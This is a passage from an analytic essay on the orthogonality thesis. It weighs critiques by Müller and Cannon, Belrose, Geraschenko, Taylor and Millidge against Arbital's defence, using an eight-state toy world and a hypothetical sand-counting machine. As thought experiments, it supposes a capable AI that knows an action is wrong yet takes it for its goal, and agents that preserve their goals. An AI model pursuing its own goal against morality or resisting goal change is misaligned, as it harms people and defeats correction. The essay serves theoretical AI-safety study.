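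The Gandhi example therefore supports the thesis best for agents that already have a definite goal and use it to judge possible changes. It is less informative about a trained network whose preferences vary with the prompt. Such a network might settle on a different goal as it became more capable, and we can't tell which one from the example. This uncertainty matters for predicting what developers will build, but it doesn't make a stable sand counter impossible.

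Müller and Cannon also consider defending the orthogonality thesis with relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. They object that people who warn about AI don't state or justify this assumption. Arbital denies that the thesis needs relativism. A paperclip maximiser works out which action leads to the most paperclips, and that question has a factual answer whether or not some goals are truly better than others. The machine never uses moral questions to decide what to do, so it isn't disagreeing with anyone about morality.

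Another defence is that an AI might know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon ask whether this is possible, and whether a superintelligent AI with no motivation could exist or be dangerous. But an AI can lack moral motivation without lacking all motivation. The sand counter might know that an action is wrong and still be strongly motivated to take it because more sand would get counted.

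Some philosophers would say that such a machine isn't truly intelligent or doesn't truly understand morality. Arbital replies that a machine able to build a structure around a star to collect energy could still do so, whatever anyone called it. A more serious possibility is that no mind can plan well across many domains without also acquiring moral motivation, which would contradict the thesis. Müller and Cannon don't show that planning and moral motivation are connected, but an argument from the definition of intelligence can't rule out that connection either.

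Arbital's evidence against such a connection comes from mathematical designs for agents that work with any goal. Some of these agents reason about themselves and preserve their goals. But as of early 2017, the computing time they needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about, meaning that the exponent itself grew exponentially. The designs are strong evidence that capable agents with any goal are possible in principle, but weaker evidence about practical machines, because an efficient version might be possible for some goals and not others.

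### Trivial, false or unintelligible?

In *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, Belrose (2024) introduced a recorded discussion of the thesis with Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher. According to the LessWrong reply *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, Belrose calls the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". Each of these criticisms applies to a different interpretation of the thesis.

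The thesis looks trivial if it means only that a highly intelligent agent with a strange goal is logically possible. If intelligence is skill in pursuing whatever goal an agent has, it is hard to see what could rule out such an agent. The reply to Belrose argues that even this modest claim has been useful. Yudkowsky once argued for building artificial general intelligence quickly because it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it. The reply credits his later change of mind to his reasoning about orthogonality and related topics. A commenter objected that there were other ways to reject his original argument. Still, some people may need to hear a claim that others find obvious, and Müller and Cannon doubt a version of this one.

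The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. It would be true even if a million training runs produced no sand counters, provided that someone could in principle build one. Neither Bostrom nor Arbital claims that all combinations are equally likely. Some are much likelier than others, because developers choose what to build and how to train it. As a commenter on the reply to Belrose noted, the thesis is compatible with any probability, from 0 to 1, that an AI will have bad goals. Anyone who argues that dangerous goals are likely therefore needs further evidence about how people develop AI.

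Geraschenko (2016) had similarly complained that people can defend a true but useless version of the thesis and then rely on a useful but implausible one. He asked whether arbitrarily powerful agents could have circular preferences, and reported that supporters of the thesis said no, because circular preferences don't count as goals. He suspected that an agent's understanding of ideas such as symmetry would also restrict its goals. If supporters could exclude any goal offered as a counterexample, nothing could refute the thesis. They can avoid this by stating the exclusions in advance, as Armstrong does.

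The charge that the thesis is unintelligible is strongest when people picture it as a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Taylor, a critic of the thesis, considers orthogonality a bad metaphor and finds Bostrom's wording ambiguous. Müller and Cannon also doubt that either goals or intelligence can be ordered along a single line. Sand counting, chess and world peace, for example, have no obvious order. The goal-by-goal version needs neither axis, because it concerns only how well an agent could achieve a particular goal if it wanted to. That question is clear, at least for goals whose achievement people know how to measure.

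### The cost of being able to change goals

Millidge's objection starts from how AI systems work. The thesis brings to mind a machine whose world model, planner and reward function are separate parts. The planner uses the model to predict the results of possible actions and uses the reward function to rank them. Replacing the reward function would give the machine a new goal without affecting the other parts. The planner in the eight-state world works this way.

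Many reinforcement learning systems have no such separation. Planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation, so training stores the results of planning in the network as a policy or as estimates of future reward. A policy that works well for one reward function may work badly for another. Millidge adds that a network trained only to earn a particular reward may never learn facts irrelevant to that reward. Someone who changed the goal later couldn't recover those facts from the network.

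To see the trade-off in the eight-state world, suppose that each state has four possible actions, and that the same action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A policy for reaching one target stores one of four actions for each of the eight states, which takes 16 bits. A complete map stores the next state for all 32 combinations of state and action, at 3 bits each, which takes 96 bits. A machine that will only ever have one goal therefore needs much less storage for a policy than for a map. Separate policies for seven targets would take 112 bits, which is more than the map. But to use the map, the machine would also need a planner, and would have to plan again for each new target.

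Millidge concludes that complete separation is one end of a range, and that people and powerful deep learning systems fall in between. A machine ready for every possible goal would have to keep knowledge it may never use and give up shortcuts that suit its actual goals.

This is a good argument about flexible machines, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis because, as commenters pointed out, the thesis allows a separate machine for each goal. Millidge accepted the criticism and moved a distinction from a footnote into the main text. In the revised post, *orthogonality in design* means that someone could build an AI to pursue any goal, and *orthogonality at runtime* means that one AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge was writing about the second idea and suggested calling it "well-factoredness".

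The strong form of the thesis still stands for the same reason. In the eight-state world, an engineer could write a 16-bit policy for any one of the eight targets, so a machine built to reach state 5 would need no more bits than one built to reach state 1. A machine needs many more bits only if it must be able to reach whichever of the eight targets it is given.

Training could still make some goals harder to instil than others. One commenter on Millidge's revised post suggested that models trained on large amounts of human text are good at pursuing goals that people might plausibly have. If so, developers might find it much easier to train a helpful assistant than a machine that wants only to count sand. Arbital mentions Christiano's related concern that perhaps only some goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems with limited computing, because developers may be able to supervise only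 goals that depend directly on what the system senses. Such an obstacle would refute the strong form if it affected every efficient design, but if it affected only current training methods, it would just limit what developers can build now.

Millidge's distinction also affects whether a machine has a level of intelligence apart from its goal. If the machine has a separate map and planner, an evaluator can replace its target and test what remains. Removing the goal from a machine that has only a policy for reaching state 1 would leave no map or planner to test. An engineer could still build an equally effective machine for each of the other seven targets, so the goal-by-goal version of the thesis can hold even for machines whose intelligence can't be separated from their goals.
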